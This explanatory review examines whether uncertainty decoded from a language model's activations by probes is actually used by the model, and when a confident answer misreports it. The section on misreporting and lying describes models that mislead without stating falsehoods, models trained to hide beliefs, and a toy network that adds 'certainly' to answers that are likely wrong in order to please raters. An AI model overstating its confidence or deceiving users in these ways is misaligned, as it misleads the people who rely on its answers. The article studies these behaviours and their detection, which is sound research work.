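# Uncertainty readable from a language model's activations and uncertainty the model uses when it answers

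## Background: confident errors and the ways to measure a model's uncertainty

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can state something false as confidently as something true, and someone who sees only the text often cannot tell the difference. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also inspect the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads those numbers, can often predict that the answer will be wrong. This does not show that the model uses the same information when it writes the answer, which is harder to establish.

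In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, what year the wrestler Yokozuna was born. The model answered 1972 without expressing any doubt, but the correct year is 1966. A probe had read the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. In a set of about 16,000 questions about birth years, the probe gave this question one of the lowest scores among those the model got wrong.

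The prompt partly explains the flat tone, since it opened with three worked examples (Barack Obama, 1961, and so on), each answered with only a year. But the format did not force the model to give a year. With the same examples in the prompt, the model replied that it did not know when asked about Victoria, whom the dataset lists as a German royal.

### From question to answer

Modern language models are transformers, a design that *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains for newcomers. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token gets a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Mistral 7B), each of which revises them.

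A layer's attention step brings information from other positions in the text to the current one, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Its feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

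Each layer adds its output to the vector already at a position, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) and most work on probes use "activation" to mean the state of that stream at one layer and one token position. In the attention step, several heads work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the positions it can read, combines information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the current position. Information the model computed at the word "Yokozuna" can therefore reach the position where the model outputs the year only through these heads.

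The activation at any position in the text can depend on earlier positions but never on later ones. The activation at the end of the question therefore cannot depend on "1972", so a probe placed there can use only information about the question, not the written answer. Likewise, a sign of error that first appears in the activations after the model has written the year cannot have affected the year. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, rely on the same rule when they study the line break directly after an answer. The activation there cannot reflect a request for a confidence rating that appears later in the prompt, so the model computed any information about confidence it contains without being asked.

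### Four measures of uncertainty

Uncertainty about Yokozuna's birth year is a lack of knowledge, since the question is essentially unambiguous and has one right answer. There are at least four ways to measure this uncertainty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list the question among those with the lowest probe scores but don't report its value on any of the four measures, so the probabilities and percentages given for it below are invented to show how each measure works.

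The **answer probability** comes from the same run that produces the answer. The probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its *T* tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Suppose the model writes 1972 one digit at a time, with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.50 and 0.40. The product is about 0.19. The experiment ran at temperature zero, where the software takes the most probable token at each step, so the answer would look the same if the product were 0.99. Longer answers multiply more factors below one, so researchers often compare answers of different lengths by taking the *T*-th root of the product, where *T* is the number of tokens. Here that turns 0.19 into 0.66. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*,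 point out that the product is the only confidence signal a language model has by construction, although choices such as taking the root change its value a good deal.

A model assigns answer probability to a string of words, so different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split that answer's probability between them. **P(True)** avoids this problem. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model the question again with a proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They then measure the probability the model assigns to (A), which doesn't require it to write anything. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) computes the same kind of score from next-token probabilities alone, and adds up the probabilities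 of variants of each word, such as "True" in capitals or with a space in front.

The model computes P(True) only when a researcher sets up a second run, after an answer exists. That run includes no explicit sign that the proposed answer was the model's own. A low P(True) for "1972" would show that the model can find fault with the year when checking it, but not whether it was doing anything similar while writing it.

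**Stated confidence** is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain" (a probability between 0.9 and 1). Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ask for a percentage before the model has answered, so a reply of "90%" would refer to the question rather than to a specific answer such as 1972.

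Of the four measures, an ordinary chatbot user can obtain only this one, along with informal cues such as hedging or a refusal. It may not match the model's token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either can be good while the other is poor, and according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which one looks better can depend on how they are measured, even when the answers are identical. High ratings for wrong answers are common, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) tries to identify the mechanisms that produce them.

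The last measure is a **probe's prediction**, and here outsiders do the decisive work. The model supplies the activations; researchers supply the labels, fit the classifier and read its output, which the model never receives. To build theirs, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran Mistral 7B on thousands of questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of quiz questions, and stored the activation at the end of each question. They let the model answer and marked each answer right or wrong. Then they averaged the activations that preceded right answers (μ_true) and those that preceded wrong ones (μ_false). The difference, w = μ_true − μ_false, is the correctness direction, and the score for a new activation *h* measures how far it lies along that direction from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

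score(h) = (h − μ)ᵀw / ‖w‖

A positive score means the question falls on the same side as those the model tends to get right. Yokozuna's score came from a direction the researchers had fitted only to trivia questions, with none from the birth-year set.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a logistic regression probe, which returns a probability instead of a bare score, and *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) trains a small three-layer network as its probe. Most researchers prefer a linear probe because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. If that sum separates right answers from wrong ones, the separation was already present in the activations, whereas a larger network might be computing it from other information there.

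One way to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, is with a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of a question. Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced the term, instead added a new output to the model and trained the entire model along with it. They sampled 30 answers to each question, so a question with 20 right answers contributed 20 examples of "I know" and 10 of "I don't know" to the training data. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, their largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Because training changed the model's weights, such results show what a model can learn to predict about itself. A probe on a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, comes closer to showing what information the model already had.

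### Ranking and calibration

Researchers grade all of these measures in two ways, and a measure can do well on one and badly on the other.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. You draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets that you would win. For example, suppose a measure gives two right answers 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

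A confidence measure is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right. Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For example, suppose ten answers have a confidence of 0.8 and five are right, while another ten have a confidence of 0.4 and four are right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15.

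Suppose a model assigns 0.95 confidence to each of its five right answers and 0.90 to each of its five wrong ones. The AUROC is a perfect 1.0 because every right answer ranks above every wrong one. But the calibration error, with one bin for each value, is 0.475, mostly because the model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are all wrong. If a model instead assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence scores can't help pick out the errors.

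Calibration error alone cannot distinguish between two situations that matter for confident falsehoods. In the first, a model's stated confidence is far too high across the board but ranks answers about as well as a probe does. Information of similar quality is then reaching the model's words, and the fault is in the scale. In the second, the probe ranks answers well but the stated confidence ranks them no better than chance, so some information was lost or never reached the model's words. Calibration error also cannot be used to evaluate the Yokozuna probe, because its score is not a probability. "One of the lowest" describes a rank, and converting it into a 10% or a 30% chance of success would require further fitting.

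### Changing the activations

Good ranking by a probe doesn't answer the main question, which is whether the model uses the uncertainty the probe reads. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which builds probes for a different purpose, states, "Probe accuracy shows what is decodable, not what the model uses." To test for use, researchers interfere with a run and watch the output, using three main techniques.

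Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. A researcher could add or subtract a multiple of the correctness direction at the end of the Yokozuna question and see whether the model changes the year, declines to answer, or gives the same answer.

Ablation removes part of a model's computation, such as an attention head's output or the part of an activation along one direction. Kumaran and colleagues use mean ablation, which replaces the original activation with the average over many other runs and so removes whatever was specific to the question. If the output changes, the run depended on what the researcher removed. If it does not change, either the model was not relying on that part or another part of the model compensated for its loss.

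Patching copies an activation from one run into another. Kumaran and colleagues first replace the activations at the answer tokens with averages, which makes the model's stated confidence collapse. They then restore the original activation at one position and one layer to see how much confidence returns. A researcher can also patch in an activation from a different question, such as one the model answers with well-founded confidence, to see whether that confidence transfers.

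All three techniques need access to the model's internals, which is why so much of the evidence comes from open models of modest size. In the case of Mistral 7B and the wrestler, they could be used to investigate which of three things happened. The model may have had no internal representation of its uncertainty, with the probe responding only to the type of question. Its activations may have contained an uncertainty signal that never reached the computation that chose the digits. Or the signal may have reached that computation but not been expressed in the answer, so that the bare "1972" misrepresented the model's uncertainty.

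## When information in a network counts as used, and when an answer misreports it

The three explanations of Mistral's "1972" differ in how far a signal of uncertainty got. The probe's score could be the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

There are four conditions to distinguish, and meeting one does not guarantee the next. Information is **decodable** if a trained probe can read it from the activations. It is **available** if it is present at the layers and positions that produce the answer, in a form that can change the answer. The model has **used** the information if it affected the answer on an ordinary run, so that removing it changes the output. An answer is a **misreport** if it expresses more or less confidence than the uncertainty available to the computation that produced it warrants. A false answer is a sincere error if it does not conflict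 with any information available to that computation.

### Three networks with the same probe score

Suppose a network answers 1,000 questions, half of them hard and half easy. It gets 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones wrong, which makes 350 wrong answers and 650 right ones. One unit, *u*, is on for every hard question and off for every easy one, and a researcher trains a probe to predict errors from *u* alone.

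The probe's AUROC is 0.77, which can be calculated from the counts by pairing a random wrong answer with a random right one. The wrong answer comes from a hard question with probability 300/350, and the right one comes from an easy question with probability 450/650, so the probe ranks the pair correctly 59% of the time. In another 36% of pairs, both questions are hard or both are easy. These pairs tie, and each tie counts as half.

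Suppose three networks all contain *u* and differ only in what happens downstream of it. The researcher erases *u* by holding it at one value, below the level that counts as on, for all 1,000 questions.

| Network | When *u* is on | Probe's AUROC | Effect of erasing *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | gives a plain answer, as always | 0.77 | none |
| B | declines to answer | 0.77 | 500 refusals disappear |
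| C | answers and adds "certainly" | 0.77 | 500 uses of "certainly" disappear |

(To get labels for B's hard questions, the researcher has to block its refusals and mark the answers it then gives.)

In A, no connection leads out of *u*, so the information is decodable but not available. Suppose A also had a connection that triggers a refusal if *u* reaches 3, while on real questions *u* is only ever 0 or 1. The information would then be available but still not used. Steering *u* up to 3 would produce refusals, but erasing it would change nothing, because the connection never operates on an ordinary run. This altered network's plain wrong answers are a borderline case of misreport, because the signal can affect the answer, but only at a strength it never reaches on ordinary runs.

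B uses *u* and misreports nothing. It declines the questions it would mostly get wrong, and 90% of the answers it gives are right. C also uses *u*, but it adds "certainly" to exactly those answers that are wrong 60% of the time. Only C might be misreporting. Its 50 errors on easy questions are not misreports, because *u* was off and nothing else in the network marked them. Of the answers with "certainly", 300 are wrong and 200 are right. If the 300 are misreports, so are the 200, because an answer misreports when its expressed confidence doesn't fit the available uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right.

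C is only a candidate, because *u* might have a different function there. Perhaps *u* responds to questions about obscure celebrities, and C learned to write about them from fan pages that use "certainly" a lot. Then *u* would predict errors, but C would use it to choose a style. To show that *u* works as uncertainty, a researcher would want to see it do so in C's other behavior. For example, when *u* is on, C might bet less on its answers, or look things up if it has a search tool.

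### Where a probe's knowledge comes from

The probe on A predicts errors although nothing in A uses *u* as a warning. The connection between *u* and errors was supplied by the researcher, who marked 1,000 answers against a key and found that A was wrong 60% of the time when *u* was on and 10% of the time when it was off. Neither figure appears in the network. If A's developers trained it further, until it got 95% of the hard questions right, *u* could stay the same. A new probe, trained on the new marks, would then predict correct answers when *u* was on.

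*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with a forecaster who relies on an uncle for stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster predicts the opposite of whatever he says and does well. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his opinions, and the uncle still buys stocks based on what he believes. A probe is like the forecaster, and the model is like the uncle. Training penalizes the probe for inaccurate probabilities and adjusts it to make them more accurate, while the model stays fixed.

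Levinstein and Herrmann also note that a probe learns to predict its labels, and many properties can match the labels on a particular dataset, such as being true, being widely believed, or being written in the style of Wikipedia. They tested this on Meta's LLaMA 30b by rebuilding probes that Azaria and Mitchell had designed to tell true statements from false ones. After training on topics such as animals and cities, the probes correctly classified 81–83% of statements about science, depending on the layer. They correctly classified only 37–41% of negated science statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated science statements reached only 53–60%.

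Another method searches, without truth labels, for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. In the same model, its accuracies were 50–57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, so it had met the sum-to-one requirement by detecting the word "not".

These probes classified statements that the researchers supplied, whereas a correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer will be right. Correctness probes face the same difficulty, since obscure names or unusual phrasing may correlate with errors in one set of questions but not in another. Control tasks, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels, can expose probes that merely memorize, but not probes that rely on a real pattern other than the intended one.

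### From decoding to representation

Neuroscientists had this argument first. In multivariate pattern analysis, a researcher trains a classifier on patterns of brain activity, often from fMRI scans, to predict what a person was looking at or doing. *Canonical template tracking*, a paper on such methods, states the usual interpretation, that decoding above chance reveals the content of the brain's representations. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false, because decodability is a poor guide to what neural activity represents. They also propose ways to improve the inference. Vilarroya (2013), in *The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms*, had already listed the step from decoded pattern to representation among the assumptions that the field had yet to justify. The question remains open for artificial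 networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information.

A system can carry information without using it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and no part of the tree has to use that information. Information of this kind also cannot be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes it from a representation, which can be false because there is something it is meant to represent. Unit *u* in network A has no such function, so it cannot misrepresent anything.

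Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three conditions that researchers can test on a language model. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

Harding measures information as the reduction in uncertainty about a property *Z* that comes from seeing the activations *h*:

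I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. In the toy case, there are 0.93 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong. Knowing *u* reduces this to 0.72, so *u* carries 0.21 bits of information about whether the answer is wrong. A successful probe is enough to show that the information condition holds, because its average loss is an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty. Networks A, B and C meet the condition equally well.

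To show that a model uses information about a property, Harding requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe for that property less certain while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged. The model's output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with 99% probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If erasing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the output changes to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention has damaged something, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

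The result of this test for network C depends on the task. Erasing *u* removes 500 misleading uses of "certainly", which makes the output a better guide to how far to trust C's answers. By Harding's standard, C is therefore not using *u* to convey its reliability. But if the task is to please people who reward a confident tone, the same erasure makes C worse at it, so C counts as using *u* for that task. Harding accepts that representation is relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general account should avoid this. The relativity is useful for questions about misreporting, because anyone who claims that a model used its uncertainty must say what the model used it for.

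Harding's last condition, possible misrepresentation, is easy to confuse with misreport. Suppose a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. Here the activation itself is wrong. A researcher can test this explanation by shifting the activations toward "noun" and checking whether the model now accepts the sentence. In a misreport, the activation may be accurate, but the answer doesn't match it. If *u* failed to turn on for a hard question in network B, B would answer without hedging and perhaps wrongly, but this wouldn't be a misreport because the answer would match *u*. Philosophers disagree about whether the condition is needed. *Representation in large language models* rejects it as a criterion, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call it redundant for truth, since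 anything that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, so that rewording a claim doesn't change the reading and negating it reverses the reading. It should be uniform, so that one method of decoding works across subjects. And the model should use it the way beliefs are used. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief fail. For example, an economist can pay people for accurate forecasts to give them a reason to reveal how confident they are, but this doesn't work for a language model because it can't receive the money.

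They wrote these requirements for beliefs about the world, but the requirements adapt well to uncertainty. A correctness direction should predict errors. It should give the same score to a question however someone phrases it, and if it scores specific answers, it shouldn't make both 1966 and 1972 probable answers to the same question. It should work across topics, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested by fitting a probe to trivia and applying it to birth years. Changing the direction should also affect how the model handles uncertain answers.

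To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and the model switches to the newspaper, the model was using that representation as a belief. But they concede that no single change in output shows that a model is using a belief in general. A model trying to deceive also does better with true beliefs, and it behaves quite differently from an honest one. The same is true of uncertainty, since B uses it by refusing to answer and C uses it by saying "certainly".

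### The argument from order

Even a signal that met all these standards would have to be present before the model wrote its answer, because an activation cannot affect tokens already written. If *u* first becomes active when the network processes the final "2" of "1972", the network could not have used it to produce the year. Even if a probe on *u* predicts the error well, *u* is not evidence that the error was insincere.

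Many truth probes read this kind of late activation. Levinstein and Herrmann take theirs from the end of a complete statement, because by then the model has processed every word. Those activations are suitable for checking whether a model represents the truth of a statement it has read, but they are poor evidence of what it represented before writing one.

The argument applies to one token at a time. If the network then writes "certainly" after the year, *u* was available for that word and could make it a misreport, even though the year itself was not one. A model that drafts an answer before giving a final one can also evaluate the draft in time to change the final answer. Layers run in order too, so in a model with 32 layers, a signal that first appears in the output of layer 30 can affect the next token only through the last two layers.

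A late signal may also be a copy of an earlier one, so finding uncertainty after the answer doesn't show that there was none before it. Researchers have to check both before and after the answer. This matters in practice because, in the experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, the confidence that a model later states forms just after the answer.

### Inert and hard-to-read information in a network that counts

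The toy networks show that the information decodable from a network could differ from the information it uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that the two do differ in a real network, a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes each patch as a token. An additional token, CLS, gathers information from the whole image, and the network uses it to make the final classification. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no errors.

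They then ran it on two images, one with a square and a rectangle and one with only the square, and copied the square's activation from the two-object run into the one-object run. Copying it in the middle layers changed the model's count from one to two, and copying in the opposite direction changed two to one. Since both images contain the square, its activation evidently carried something about the rest of the image. Linear probes, however, recovered the total count only poorly from object patches in those layers. In the final layers, the probes recovered the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

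The CLS token, which produces the answer, gave the result most relevant to confidence. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from its activation with about 90% accuracy, but replacing that activation changed the prediction only when done in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention was still writing new information into the CLS token, which reduced the effect of the replacement. So finding uncertainty at the position where a language model outputs its answer doesn't establish that it is available for the answer, because a later layer may replace it first.

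Conversely, when information in a layer affects the answer but is hard to decode, a researcher whose probe fails might wrongly conclude that the layer plays no part. It is less clear what the middle-layer patches contained. In a test with three objects, copying in the rectangle's activation raised the count from one to two but never to three. The patches may have carried a rough or partial count, or an intermediate result that other parts of the network needed to compute the total.

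Huang and Chang studied one trained network with simple artificial images and patched 20 image pairs. Their probes were linear, so more flexible probes might have read more from the middle layers. One network is enough to show that neither property guarantees the other, but not how often one occurs without the other in language models.

### Redundant pathways

Requiring use may seem too strict, because networks often hold the same information in several places. Network B could have a second unit *v* that is also on for every hard question, and decline if either unit is on. Erasing *u* alone would then leave all 500 refusals in place, just as if B ignored *u*. But *u* plainly matters in B, and erasing both units would remove the refusals.

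Removing a component can fail to show that it caused a behavior if the network has a backup. Suppose *v* is inactive while *u* works and takes over only when *u* fails. On an ordinary run, *u* alone causes the refusals, yet the refusals continue when *u* is removed. Philosophers of causation discuss the same problem with the example of a second assassin who would have fired if the first had missed.

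The objection applies to a condition on single units, but the condition defined above concerns information wherever the network holds it. Harding designed the use test to account for this. An intervention counts only if it reduces what *every* plausible probe can read, since erasing the information for one probe may leave the network another way to get it. Researchers can approximate this by training many probes, or by blanking out random parts of the activations during training so that a single probe learns to find multiple copies of the information. They can also train a linear probe, remove the direction it found, and repeat the process on what remains until linear probes fail. Amnesic probing uses this procedure.

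These methods can erase too little or too much. After repeated removal, a nonlinear probe may still recover the property, as Harding notes, and the network might too. Removing many directions can also destroy unrelated information, and the resulting damage may look like evidence that the network used the property. One safeguard is to compare the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Another, which Harding suggests for backups, is to measure the effect on the next layer's predictions, before the rest of the network can compensate.

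Adding a signal as well as erasing it can reveal dependence that either intervention alone would miss. If a researcher turns *u* on during an easy question, the version of B with two units declines and A does not, although erasing *u* alone had no effect on either. In a network that declines only when both units are on, turning on just one would not cause a refusal, but erasing either one removes the refusals.

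Redundancy mainly limits what can be concluded from a negative result. If erasing a signal alters the output as expected and random erasures don't, the network was probably using that signal. If erasing it changes nothing, this shows only that the network didn't need that copy. Other copies may remain, and later layers may recompute the question's difficulty from its words.

### Misreporting and lying

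Network C's "certainly" looks a little like a lie. On the usual definition, people lie when they assert something they believe to be false, and many philosophers add that they must intend to deceive. Someone can lie about their confidence without knowing the right answer. For example, a person who says "I'm certain it was 1972" while thinking it was probably some other year has lied about how confident they are.

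Researchers who build lie detectors for language models need a definition of lying that they can test. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) looks for cases where a model verifiably believes the opposite of what it says. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset that counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and answered incorrectly on a statement it otherwise answers correctly. The instruction is a proxy for intention and the correct answer elsewhere is a proxy for belief. An ordinary factual error provides neither. Mistral had no instruction to deceive when it got Yokozuna's birth year wrong, and if it never learned the year, changing the prompt would not bring out the right one.

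As defined here, an answer misreports the network's uncertainty if the two don't match, whether or not the network aims to mislead. A fuel gauge with its wires crossed misreports the fuel level when it reads full on an empty tank, and Network C could be built the same way. To show that C aims to mislead, we would need evidence not only of a connection from *u* to "certainly", but also that the mismatch depends on its effect on the listener. For example, C might write "certainly" to users who can't check the answer and leave it out for those who can.

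Even a mismatch is harder to establish in real answers than in network C, because someone has to decide how much confidence an answer expresses. The word "certainly" expresses confidence by its meaning, but a bare "1972" does so, if at all, because listeners expect people to hedge when they are unsure. That expectation is weak when the prompt contains three examples that give only a year. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false. An answer can therefore misreport through what it states or through what it leads people to believe.

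When a model plays a character, its answer may express the character's confidence rather than its own. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. If a prompt calls for a quizmaster who never hesitates, "certainly" suits the character, and comparing it with the model's own uncertainty may be irrelevant.

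Cooney tested four detectors on 31 open models. When a prompt had induced the lie, all four tended to do better on more capable models. Cooney also tested them on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which he verified in the models' written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because the verification favored beliefs that show up in such reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. A claim of misreport is therefore better supported by what happened to the answer when researchers changed the activations than by a belief that a probe appears to have found.

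## Studies that predict errors from activations

An answer can misreport a model's uncertainty only if the model has some, so researchers have mostly started by trying to decode uncertainty from activations. A probe given only the activations from the question can estimate whether the model will answer correctly. Given the activations from the answer too, it can estimate whether that answer is right, and comparing its estimates for several answers may identify the right one.

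### Training a model to predict its own success

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) and P(IK) on language models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. With no worked examples in the prompt, the models typically gave their own answers a P(True) close to 50%. Adding twenty worked examples mainly improved calibration rather than ranking. With those examples, answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

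Performance improved again when the prompt included five of the model's own attempts at the question, especially on tasks with short answers, such as trivia. But these attempts are evidence the model doesn't have when it writes a single answer. If five attempts to name the third US president produce four different names, the disagreement is visible in the prompt. A low P(True) in that case doesn't show that the model had any usable sign of uncertainty when it wrote the first name.

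P(IK) required training the whole model on a record of its own right and wrong answers. The estimate therefore comes from an altered model, whereas in plain introspection the original model would report on itself without first being given its results.

After training on trivia, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and was well calibrated. On other tasks, P(IK) sometimes still ranked questions well but was poorly calibrated. For arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.93, but the Brier score was 0.19. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.) Training on trivia, arithmetic and two other tasks lowered the Brier score for arithmetic to 0.04.

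Results were worst on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. P(IK) was low throughout, the AUROC fell to 0.61, and the Brier score of 0.43 was worse than that of a constant 50% prediction. Training on trivia alone mostly made the model underconfident on other tasks. Training on all four tasks instead made it overconfident on a fifth, a set of math word problems called GSM8K.

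Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflected something about the particular model or only how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining data. On 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On 826 that only B answered correctly, the averages were 0.41 for A and 0.48 for B. Each model's average was therefore slightly higher than the other's on the questions only it answered correctly. When A was trained to predict B's results, it reached an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.87 for B predicting its own. The two models did equally well when trained to predict A's results. If P(IK) depended heavily on a model's access to its own uncertainty, models should have had a larger advantage in predicting their own results.

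### Probes that read only the question

Burns, Ye and colleagues found in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that a model's activations can reveal whether a statement is true or false. Azaria and Mitchell reported a similar result with trained probes the next year, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Their title overstates the result, because a model can process a false statement without lying. Such probes also later had trouble with negated sentences, which casts doubt on the word "knows".

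Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested their question-only probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted a correctness direction to trivia questions and then applied it to five other datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models. It also covers each model's stated confidence and a text classifier that uses a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question instead of the activations.

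| Questions about | Correctness direction | Stated confidence | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

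Stated confidence ranked questions better than the direction in only three of the 36 comparisons. Two were on the word problems, where no method worked well. The third was on arithmetic with the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, where stated confidence scored 0.91 and the direction scored 0.84.

Several of the stated-confidence scores were almost exactly 0.50, which is what a model gets if it writes the same percentage for every question. In those cases, the model may not be responding usefully to the request for a percentage. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also didn't compare the direction with answer probability, so their results don't show whether answer probability ranked answers any worse than the direction did.

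On trivia, the text classifier, which had no information about the models' internal states, beat the direction for five of the six models. A good score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found anything like confidence. But on new subjects (birth years, cities and medals), the direction beat the text classifier in 17 of 18 comparisons, so it probably picks up more than the topics and phrasing of trivia questions.

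As with P(IK), the probe's ranking of questions transferred better than the scale of its scores. On birth-year questions, the Mistral 7B probe had an AUROC of 0.76, but with a cutoff chosen on trivia, it sorted them into likely right and likely wrong with an accuracy of only 0.52. A direction and cutoff fitted to birth-year questions reached an accuracy of 0.72.

Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", despite instructions to answer in a fixed format. These questions tended to lie at the far negative end of the direction, lower than those the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction also measures confidence, and that a model says it doesn't know only when its confidence is very low.

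This correlation links the probe's score to the model's behavior, which most probe results don't do. But the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they fitted the direction, so any such replies to trivia questions would have made the direction partly track those replies. The same correlation would also appear if the model declined for another reason that tends to accompany errors, such as an unfamiliar name.

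If the score measures confidence, it can separate errors that look alike in the model's answers. Mistral gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and this question had one of the highest scores among those it got wrong. That looks like a sincere error, since the activations showed little sign of doubt. The answer for Yokozuna had one of the lowest scores, so it may still be a misreport.

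### Mathematics, code and longer reasoning

The direction failed on word problems partly because it transferred poorly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports better results with logistic regression probes trained on mathematics. The probes use activations from one of the last few positions in the prompt, after the problem and before the answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model built for mathematics, their AUROC averaged 0.84 over three sets of problems, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used the words in the problem and 0.61 for one that used only the problem's length. The probes' average is less reliable because one of the three sets contains only 30 problems.

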